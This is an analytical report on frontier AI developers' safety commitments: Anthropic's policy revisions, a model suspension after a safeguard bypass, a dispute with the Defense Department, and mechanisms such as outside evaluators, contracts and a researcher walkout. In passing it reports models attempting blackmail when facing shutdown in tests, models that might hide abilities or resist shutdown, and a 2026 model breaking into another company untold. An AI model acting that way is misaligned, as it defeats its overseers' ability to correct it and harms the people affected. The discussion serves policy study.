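Anthropic had also covertly limited some of Fable 5's capabilities. A day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit can stop misusers from succeeding, but it can't deter them, because they don't know it exists.

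On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company said the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without details of the security concern.

The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged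 harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic therefore suspended the model to obey an order rather than to keep a promise. The suspension still shows how much a withdrawal can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Every customer lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a report that, by Anthropic's account, involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it named weaker models that could do the same things. Nothing suggests that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn, but someone who did might have caused a withdrawal with a similar report.

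Anthropic has since proposed scoring bypasses by four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

A bypass that only unlocked capabilities that weaker models already have would score low on the first of these. Such a scale would make it harder to provoke a withdrawal with a trivial finding, but someone would still have to judge the scores.

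The suspension is poor evidence on whether threatening to withdraw a model deters attackers, because nobody had announced that misuse would lead to withdrawal. If attackers learned anything from it, it was probably that a withdrawal would be short, which gives them less to lose. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, whom it describes as a White House AI adviser, as saying that the administration wanted Fable 5 back in general release "as soon as possible".

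There is little direct evidence of deterrence. Developers have mostly tied their published commitments to their models' capabilities or their rivals' actions, so there has been little chance to see how misusers respond to a threat of withdrawal. A fall in misuse after one developer made such a threat would be convincing evidence if similar companies that had made no threat saw no fall. Statements by arrested attackers could also help. Anthropic's 99 percent figure measures how often a safeguard blocks one known technique, so it does not show how many people decided against an attack.

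### When the feared misuser is the government

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, one of its most powerful customers, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

Most of the facts are undisputed, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms governing the department's use had always excluded both purposes. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not these two. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly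 offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it preferred.

Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, responded on February 24 with an ultimatum that expired at 5 p.m. three days later.

| Who | What they said they would do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep the two limits, and help the department change suppliers if they could not agree | Kept the limits and, after the government acted, sued it |
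| Hegseth | Designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not give in, and bar it from working with the department, its partners and other agencies | Announced the designation on February 27 and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic |
| Hegseth, as an alternative | Perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits | Did not invoke it, as far as the court's order shows |
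| President Trump | Force Anthropic to comply, with civil and criminal consequences, if it did not help during a six-month phase-out | Ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |

Trump announced his order more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, an under secretary was still sending it contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

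Anthropic's limits were contractual, and the company could not enforce them by technical means once it had supplied a model to the department. The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model already in use. The department argued that Anthropic might instead build its own moral judgments into a model before delivering it.

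The department had much less to lose from a break than Anthropic did. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government's measures stood, including at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

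By accepting that risk, Anthropic gave other customers good reason to believe it would enforce its limits. This was a costly signal of the kind Fearon described, although it concerned a limit on use and not a promise to stop development. But Anthropic could only refuse to supply Claude for these purposes, and the department could look for another company's AI. Other suppliers also saw how much a refusal could hurt a company, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

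Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. The California court blocked the government's measures in March. On August 27, it ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. Its permanent injunction still applies to the broader measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

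The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25. Mondaq explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second law covers "any person". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why". The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

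The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a republished news report. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Such training is one of the main ways developers deny help to people who would misuse their models. If the ruling stands, a developer that openly builds in these restrictions could lose military business because of them.

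On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

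The government kept working with Anthropic in other areas. In April, during the litigation, the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The California court found this hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was an intolerable risk.

### Deleting the weights

A developer can re-release a model it has withdrawn, but it can't undo the deletion of the weights. Threatening deletion deters misusers little more than threatening withdrawal, because they lose the same access either way. It also gives anyone who wants to hurt the developer a stronger reason to trigger the commitment.

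Deletion works better as a way to deny access to a model than as a threat of punishment, since nobody can steal weights that no longer exist. But the developer has to be able to destroy every copy. If Anthropic deleted its copy of a model it had supplied to the Department of War, the department's copy would still work.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving, rather than deleting, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Olle Häggström's *On model weight preservation* lists its reasons. Some users are attached to old models, and researchers want to study them. In simulated tests, models that faced being shut down had sometimes attempted blackmail, and Anthropic hoped preserving models would make such behavior less likely. It also thought the models' own welfare might matter.

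Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks these reasons have considerable force together, but he objects to the one about blackmail. He argues that people should not have built an AI if they have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking it.

Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights could prevent it from dealing with an emergency. He imagines the company discovering, months after a release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons or improving itself. Tests before release miss some abilities, and a capable enough model might hide them. Anthropic would have to shut the model down quickly. Häggström argues that keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out of the company's control. He says Anthropic should break its promise in that case, and that because the case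 is plausible, it should not have made the promise.

The argument is strongest if no form of storage is safe enough. One reader suggested keeping the dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study it for a limited time before deleting it. That would address much of Häggström's concern, but it would still break a promise to preserve the model for the life of the company. Karnofsky's if-then commitment also conflicts with that promise, since it would forbid a developer to keep a dangerous model it could not protect from terrorists.

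Anthropic could resolve the conflict by naming the dangerous abilities that would override its promise. But a model with one of those abilities might then have a reason to hide it or resist shutdown, which is the kind of behavior the promise was supposed to discourage.

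## Do such commitments reassure safety advocates, and should they?

In 2023, many safety advocates welcomed companies' promises to pause under stated conditions, largely because they hoped governments would turn the promises into law. Lawmakers have since drawn on the idea in some laws, but Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause. Advocates can still use such promises to hold companies to account, but the promises give them little reason to stop pressing for laws.

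### The hopes of 2023

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're not ready*, thought people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is could all support a pause that took effect only under certain conditions. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if developers built very advanced AI soon. But some people found these dangers far-fetched, others expected safety research to keep up, and others cared more about keeping the United States ahead.

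He also feared that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce only a partial one. For example, a government might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving their algorithms and stockpiling chips, so progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. One reader replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for an enforced global pause. Another doubted that the public would support a pause that also covered hardware, because it would destroy jobs and hurt the stock market.

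Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft its Responsible Scaling Policy, described how such policies could lead to a lasting solution. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger imagined four steps:

1. Companies promise to stop when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet safety targets.
2. Governments use these promises as the basis for binding rules.
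3. Researchers learn to understand models well enough to rule out hidden aims, and governments make this a condition for building models that might be able to take over.
4. Companies that cannot meet the condition have to wait until they can.

Hubinger argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies have accepted safety standards and the rest are continuing without them. He also thought companies would promise more readily if the strictest conditions applied only to future models, because people give up future value more easily than present value. But for the same reason, such promises are weak evidence of what a company will do once the valuable model exists.

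Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped refine the idea, estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good policy, carried out well, might cut the risk tenfold. He did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for law, but supported them partly because he expected them to make effective law more likely. He said he would have significant reservations if he thought they made such law harder to achieve. METR, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described the policies as a first step.

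### Vague triggers and less pressure for law

Critics doubted that the triggers were clear enough to hold developers to. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) compared Anthropic's policy with nuclear safety rules. American regulators require reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage to at most once in 10,000 years, but Anthropic had not said how much risk it would accept. simeon_c argued that a company could easily move a threshold that had no number. The post also criticized the exception for reckless rivals as a "white knight clause that kills commitments".

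In *Responsible Scaling*, the policy institute IAPS asked Anthropic and other companies to define risk thresholds that others could verify. In the discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, one participant called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions."

Defenders replied that nobody knew how to write better thresholds. The later record supports both sides. Anthropic's test results turned out to be ambiguous, as critics of vague triggers might have expected. But simeon_c had proposed using panels of experts and forecasters to estimate the risks, and had not supplied thresholds that Anthropic could simply have adopted.

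Other critics feared that the policies would reduce pressure for legislation by persuading officials that companies had the problem under control. A reader of Christiano's essay thought companies would lobby governments to adopt their own weak framework. Some campaigners accused their colleagues of praising the policies in public while privately believing that all progress toward AGI should stop. Karnofsky acknowledged that governments might hold back from regulating or copy the companies' policies into law. But he expected people to treat industry policies as a minimum if there was political support for stricter rules.

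By early 2025, a reader of Hubinger's essay thought the plan looked worse. The reader saw no likely way for 80 percent of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time, and noted that Anthropic itself had not yet written its requirements for ASL-4, the next safety level it had promised to define.

### Reactions to version 3.0

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, some of its strongest critics agreed that the promise had been unworkable. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place, thought Anthropic should never have published the old policy, given its aims. He said the company was right to abandon the policy but should still answer for breaking its word.

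Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking any particular rule. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, listed ways Anthropic might have benefited from the promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied to each.

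| Whom the promise may have influenced | Evidence or claim | Thomas's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | In 2023, Hubinger told one that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" | Staff probably did dismiss critics this way, but this is a poor example |
| Potential recruits | Ó hÉigeartaigh said Anthropic used the promise to attract people worried about safety | It played some role, but the idea that Anthropic would not push the frontier mattered more |
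| Governments | Anthropic promoted voluntary commitments when there was more appetite for strict rules | The aim was to make such commitments easier to turn into law |
| Investors | Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this plausible but could not confirm it | He would not discuss fundraising, but noted that one early round came before the policy |

Habryka added that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Thomas conceded that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism.

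Thomas also revealed that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. That May, Anthropic still opened version 2.2 by recalling its public commitment. Outsiders therefore kept relying on the promise for about 13 months after employees could have learned that Anthropic might drop it.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had promised. If it promised only to follow whatever policy was in force, it kept its word. But when critics asked whether the company would really pause, employees pointed to the policy's firm language. Someone hearing that could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would not remove the condition for pausing as it came closer to being met.

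Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any confidence in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader searched for a written prediction and found none, but Habryka recalled Yudkowsky making such predictions clearly at a 2024 gathering, in front of more than 30 people. This supports Yudkowsky's claim, but nobody can score the forecast without the exact words or a probability. Hubinger had instead predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause. His prediction was easier to check because Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, where the probability had fallen to about zero by April 2026.

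Yudkowsky also said that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had broken every promise to do something safe and expensive later as soon as the promise came due. That is an overstatement, because Anthropic did introduce its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, although it also narrowed the security standard. The record so far better supports the more limited claim that companies are more likely to keep safety promises when they can do so without stopping development.

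### Is an honest revision better?

Anthropic's defenders argued that an honest revision was better than a promise nobody would keep. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how favorable the political environment would be and was now looking for the commitments that would have the most influence. Thomas felt something like grief for the spirit of the original policy, but thought fixing precise thresholds years in advance led companies to work on the wrong things. He urged critics to examine whether the new policy would make AI safer, and not to discuss only the broken promise.

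Habryka replied that a company cannot learn which firm commitments work by making some and then changing them, because commitments it changes are not firm. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should stop calling its plans commitments and say it was "intending" to do them. Karnofsky, defending the change, had complained that people treated the old policy as a set of hard commitments. Mowshowitz pointed out that people's anger when a company broke a commitment was the only thing enforcing it.

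However, anger at broken promises can discourage companies from making promises at all. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who had stopped taking Anthropic's statements at face value, was distressed that advocates were punishing the company more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for taking safety less seriously. If companies conclude that they will be punished more for breaking a promise than for never making one, they will promise less. Advocates could reduce this problem by expecting at least as much of companies that promised less, while still criticizing Anthropic for letting people rely on its promise.

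Critics also complained in early 2026 that Anthropic was citing a lack of political will for slowing down when its leaders had done little to create that will and had sometimes dismissed the idea of a pause. Amodei partly answered this complaint in his September essay, but by then Anthropic had withdrawn its promise.

### Did the policies lead to regulation?

Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether if-then commitments had helped bring about regulation. Habryka argued that the commitments had drawn talent and money into testing models, when advocates should have been explaining the danger of human extinction directly to policymakers. He saw more political interest in measures that would slow companies immediately, such as making developers liable for harm or banning new data centers. The California bill SB 1047 included liability, and Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress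 had called for data center moratoriums. Habryka said nobody had worked out how a government could make a model's test results trigger regulation.

Karnofsky thought political will for any kind of slowdown had been weaker than he had hoped. He saw this as even stronger evidence against campaigning for an immediate pause, which he thought had achieved nothing. By contrast, he saw significant elements of companies' safety policies in SB 53, a California law, and in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. He also thought the general idea of testing for dangerous capabilities and adding suitable safeguards had changed how companies behave.

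Habryka and Karnofsky were partly comparing different things. Habryka counted any measure that would slow AI as an alternative to if-then commitments, while Karnofsky thought it fairer to compare a specific campaign for those commitments with a specific campaign for a pause. Habryka also first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around the policy, but later in the exchange he estimated that the policy was responsible for 15 to 20 percent of it.

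Karnofsky's argument that the policies influenced law is the stronger one, but the influence fell short of Hubinger's plan. OpenAI left its promise to stop out of the framework it wrote for Californian and European rules, so it evidently believed those rules did not require such a promise. Habryka's alternatives have not clearly done better, since California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Nobody can observe what would have happened if advocates had put the same effort into direct regulation.

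### Promises that developers never made

Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment causing alarm. One proposed remedy is *retroactive if-then commitments*, in which developers imagine what they would have promised in 2020, before they got used to the capabilities and failures of current AI, and then act as if they had made that promise.

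A developer in 2020 might have promised to pause if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its trainers' aims. The proposal's author argues that models have now met or nearly met such conditions, and that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary precautions and companies have put them in place. The break-ins of 2026 strengthen this argument, because many people in 2020 would probably have said that a model was misaligned if it broke into another company without being told to.

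This exercise is useful because it makes people explain why something that would once have alarmed them no longer does. They may have become complacent, but they may also have learned that an old trigger was a poor measure of danger, as Anthropic did with its quick biology tests. Researchers have also learned much about misbehavior by studying models that in 2020 would have seemed too dangerous to build.

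The exercise cannot show that a developer has broken its word, because no developer made these promises. Anyone choosing the triggers now knows which have already occurred and could pick those to justify a pause. It would be fairer to use predictions and policies written at the time, and to ask developers to explain publicly what they have learned since. The proposed condition for ending the pause would also be hard to apply, because safety researchers often disagree.

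### How companies did with easier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting what models can and cannot do, but none was a promise to stop developing AI.

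Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator this material showed it had met. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team discussed the cases on which the two disagreed.

| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
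| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (signed in July 2024) | 13.3% |

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company could have kept a promise without getting credit for it. It could also get credit for doing very little. For example, most companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produced either. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since companies may have planned the same measures anyway.

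Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues report the average score for this as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent. Only the lower figure is possible, because the highest score was 66.7 percent, and the average would be just 20.8 percent even if all five remaining companies had scored that high. Companies may have disclosed little about security to avoid helping thieves, but advocates then can't tell whether a company is withholding details or neglecting security.

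In May 2024, 20 companies made a much more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul. They committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. They also promised to publish safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. So only 60 percent had taken even this easy step, compared with the 80 percent that Hubinger imagined accepting safety standards.

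### What an advocate should infer

Advocates learn from a promise what a company is willing to say it will do, and they can hold the company to it. But a promise should not persuade them to push less hard for a law. Suppose a law that binds every developer has a 20 percent chance of passing if advocates press for it and a 10 percent chance if one company's promise persuades them to relax, and that a kept promise is worth 30 percent as much as the law, about the most that one lab's restraint achieved in Gan's model. Advocates who relax are then better off than they would have been without the promise only if the company has more than a 37 percent chance of keeping it. If they keep pressing, they gain from any chance that the company will keep its word. They could gain even from a promise the company later breaks, if it helps persuade legislators first.

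When a company withdraws a promise, advocates should trust its other promises less, especially those that would become hard to keep in similar circumstances. They should also consider what they can learn about the danger from the withdrawal. Anthropic expected to reach demanding thresholds soon, which gives advocates a reason to press harder for outside rules. But they should not trust Anthropic less than a rival just because Anthropic withdrew a promise firmer than any the rival had made.

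A sacrifice that no promise required is better evidence of what a company values than a promise to make one later. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for its stand against the Department of War, and found more hope in a company taking a stand now than in one saying it would do so later. However, Anthropic could take that stand and remain at the frontier of AI, so the stand is weak evidence that the company would stop building models.

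Even a company that cares deeply about safety might not stop if it believes the world is safer with it in the race. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that a company that believes this can never decide not to race. That is too strong, because its leaders could change their minds. But advocates need to know what would make them do so. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky says he has written down the circumstances in which he would support Anthropic pausing alone. If Karnofsky published them, advocates could judge whether those circumstances were likely to arise before it was too late, and ask Anthropic's leaders whether they agreed.

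## What could bind a developer to its commitment?

Outsiders can hold a developer to a promise only if they can tell when the developer has broken it and can make breaking it worse for the developer than keeping it. So far, no mechanism clearly lets them do both for a promise to halt AI development. A developer may also be unable to keep a promise it made sincerely.

### What one lab can promise

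A careful developer might want to promise that its AI will stay below a stated level of danger, and also that a less careful rival will not overtake it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when both promises can hold. The first is a *risk ceiling*, which limits the danger of catastrophe in any month, and the second is a *development deadline*, which limits how late the lab may reach any level of capability. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that halted. In the paper a regulator makes the promises and the lab obeys, but the arithmetic is the same if the lab makes them itself.

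The example takes its 18-month takeoff period and 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from Gan's model of racing labs. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months (18 plus 12), which seems enough.

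But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and the lab would have to break one promise or the other. In general, it can keep both only if

*a* ≥ ln(*h*/*c*) / [*q* × (*T* + *L*)]

Here *a* is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumption, *h* is the monthly danger of the final model before any safety research, and *c* is the ceiling. *q* is the fastest possible rate of learning when *a* is 1, *T* is the time development takes at full speed, and *L* is the permitted delay. In the example this comes to 4.05 / (0.236 × 30), or 0.57.

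The lab also needs computing power to build the model, so meeting this condition is not enough. Gan describes a plan that would work, called *learn-then-replay*. The lab spends the first year on safety research alone and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that first year, so it can do the research it had originally planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

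| Productivity of safety research (1 = Gan's assumption) | Can the lab keep both promises? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 or more | Yes, by learn-then-replay |

At 0.69, the plan cuts the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months. At 1, a version less harmful to customers would deprive them of about half the value of the first two years' service. Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing, but a company without customers would struggle to pay for it. A lone lab may therefore find the promises harder to keep than these figures suggest.

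The figures 0.57 and 0.69 are based on illustrative judgments, so they are not estimates for real labs. They do show that a lab that makes both promises today can't know whether it will be able to keep both, and should say which one it would give up. Anthropic's current policy implies that staying ahead takes priority, because its promise to delay when it has a clear lead lapses once that lead is no longer significant.

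A lab could instead promise something it fully controls, such as how it divides its computing power. In Gan's example, a lab that limited capability research to 7.7 percent and gave safety research 25 percent would finish exactly a year late, however productive the safety research was. Outsiders could check this more easily than an estimate of risk, although they might struggle to tell safety research from capability research. But the lab could no longer promise a level of safety. If the safety research produced nothing useful, going slower would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer.

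### Outside judges and embedded evaluators

For most triggers, developers now decide for themselves whether the condition has occurred. An outside judge would make it harder for a company to avoid an expensive measure by deciding that its trigger had not been met. The judge could announce that it had been, but enforcement would have to come from a regulator, a court or public pressure. The company could still evade its commitment by choosing a lenient judge or withholding test results.

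The judge also needs something to measure. OpenAI published a proposal for regulating frontier AI in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail on how federal rules would override state laws than on thresholds, measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. Most of what the system needed to work did not yet exist.

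Compliance with a monthly risk ceiling would be especially hard to judge. If the true risk of a catastrophe were 1 percent a month, the chance of a year without one would be 89 percent. At 2 percent a month, the chance would still be 78 percent. The judge could therefore learn very little from a year without a catastrophe about whether a company had stayed under a 1 percent ceiling, and would have to rely on expert opinion and indirect tests.

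Embedded evaluators could help by giving the judge better information. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access to a lab's infrastructure as employees have. Such an evaluator might learn that a training run had started, or that a model had failed a test, without waiting for management to report it. The company would then find it harder to avoid a trigger by testing less or by postponing its assessment until its safeguards were ready.

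These evaluators have less power than the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to. A supervisor has legal powers and a bank can't dismiss one, whereas METR assesses Anthropic by agreement. Such an evaluator can object or publish its findings, but it can't stop a training run. The company can decline to renew the arrangement, which gives an evaluator that hopes to return a reason to be lenient. The company can also limit what the evaluator sees. Developers have already given evaluators less access than they promised, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report.

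A developer could address some of these worries by agreeing in advance to a fixed term and to the evaluator's right to publish whether a trigger has occurred. Publishing only that would reveal few trade secrets, but the developer would still decide whether to stop.

### Boards and contracts

A company can give the power to order a halt to a body outside its management. OpenAI's nonprofit has a board committee that can stop a release, and Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body can act faster than a court and see confidential evidence. But management may control much of the information the body receives, and shareholders or staff may resist its decision. OpenAI's board, for example, had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

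Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. This gives them more freedom to stop but does not oblige them to. Anthropic has also had many more shareholders to answer to since its stock market listing on November 19, which raised $81.3 billion according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company could bind itself more firmly by writing its promise into its certificate of incorporation. The board would then need shareholder approval to remove the promise, but shareholders might gladly give it if a halt was about to cost them money.

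A developer can sign a contract that gives an outsider the right to sue. Suppose it deposits $2 billion with a third party and loses the money if it trains a model past a stated threshold without the promised safeguards. If breaking the promise is worth $10 billion and there is a 90 percent chance that someone will prove it, the developer expects to gain $10 billion and lose $1.8 billion. The deposit would have to exceed about $11 billion to deter the developer. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a payment they regard as a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm, so the developer might recover its deposit in court.

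The choice of the other party to the contract matters as much as the size of the deposit. Schelling's stricter definition of a promise requires someone who can enforce it or release the speaker from it. A customer who wants the new model would probably release the developer, while a charity that would receive the deposit would not. A rival would also want to enforce the contract, but an agreement between competitors to limit their work raises antitrust problems. Other contracts may make stopping harder, because a developer that withdraws a model could owe damages to customers who paid for it.

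### A walkout by researchers

Staff could also carry out a drastic measure without their company's consent. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge by which individual researchers would promise to stop working on more capable AI for at least a set number of months if enough employees at every leading lab signed the same statement. The proposal names seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It leaves open how many signatures would be needed and how long the walkout would last, and nobody has launched the pledge yet.

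Researchers would sign under their real names and prove where they work. Until the trigger occurred, the website would keep the names secret and publish only the number of signatures at each lab, without naming the labs. A signer could keep the pledge by taking a sabbatical, going on unpaid leave, or coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research.

This reciprocal commitment addresses the fear of acting alone. A researcher who quits by herself loses her job and slows her company very little. Under the pledge, she does not have to risk her job until many others have promised to walk out too. Even before any walkout, the public could use the running total to gauge how many researchers are willing to make a sacrifice, since signing suggests more willingness than answering a survey does.

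But nobody could make the signers walk out. Once the trigger occurred, each would still be tempted to stay at work while the others took the risk, and the only penalty for staying would be embarrassment when the names became public. The proposal also lets people revoke their signatures if their circumstances change. As the total neared the trigger, signers would know to prepare, but hesitant signers would also know to withdraw, and employers would have time to respond.

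Signers could lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences than unemployment. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem of verifying a work email address without alerting the employer.

Requiring signatures from every lab reassures researchers that rivals will not pull ahead, but it also lets one reluctant workforce block the walkout. If each of the seven labs independently had an 80 percent chance of getting the signatures it needed, the chance that all seven succeeded would be only 21 percent. One reader of the proposal calculated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would have to include them. The reader also suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The proposal's author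 agreed that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect, and it will run out sooner if AI takes over more of the research.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, are mainly transparency laws. Such laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, as Anthropic explains in the summary of its own proposal for regulation. This helps turn nonbinding statements into commitments that constrain the company, because California can penalize a company that does not follow the framework it published under SB 53.

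The company still chooses what the framework contains, so OpenAI could leave out its promise to halt. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he describes the two as one submission for the law and another "for real". Any law that punishes companies for breaking voluntary promises gives them a reason to put less in writing. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by setting the minimum content themselves.

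Anthropic supported both state laws, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei argued that it was time to go beyond transparency, and compared powerful AI models to airplanes that need technical testing. His essay of November 30 made the idea more specific. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes the five principles he proposed for a federal law that would cover only the leading developers:

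- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every leading developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
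- An agency would set capability thresholds, and a model could not pass one without matching improvements in safety.

A regulator's power to block training would matter most for these commitments, because someone other than the developer could then stop a training run. It would also solve much of the problem of timing, since a company that feared a rival would not have to trust it if the same regulator could stop them both. Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. Until there is such a law, little binds Anthropic to its recent steps, which Amodei presents as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

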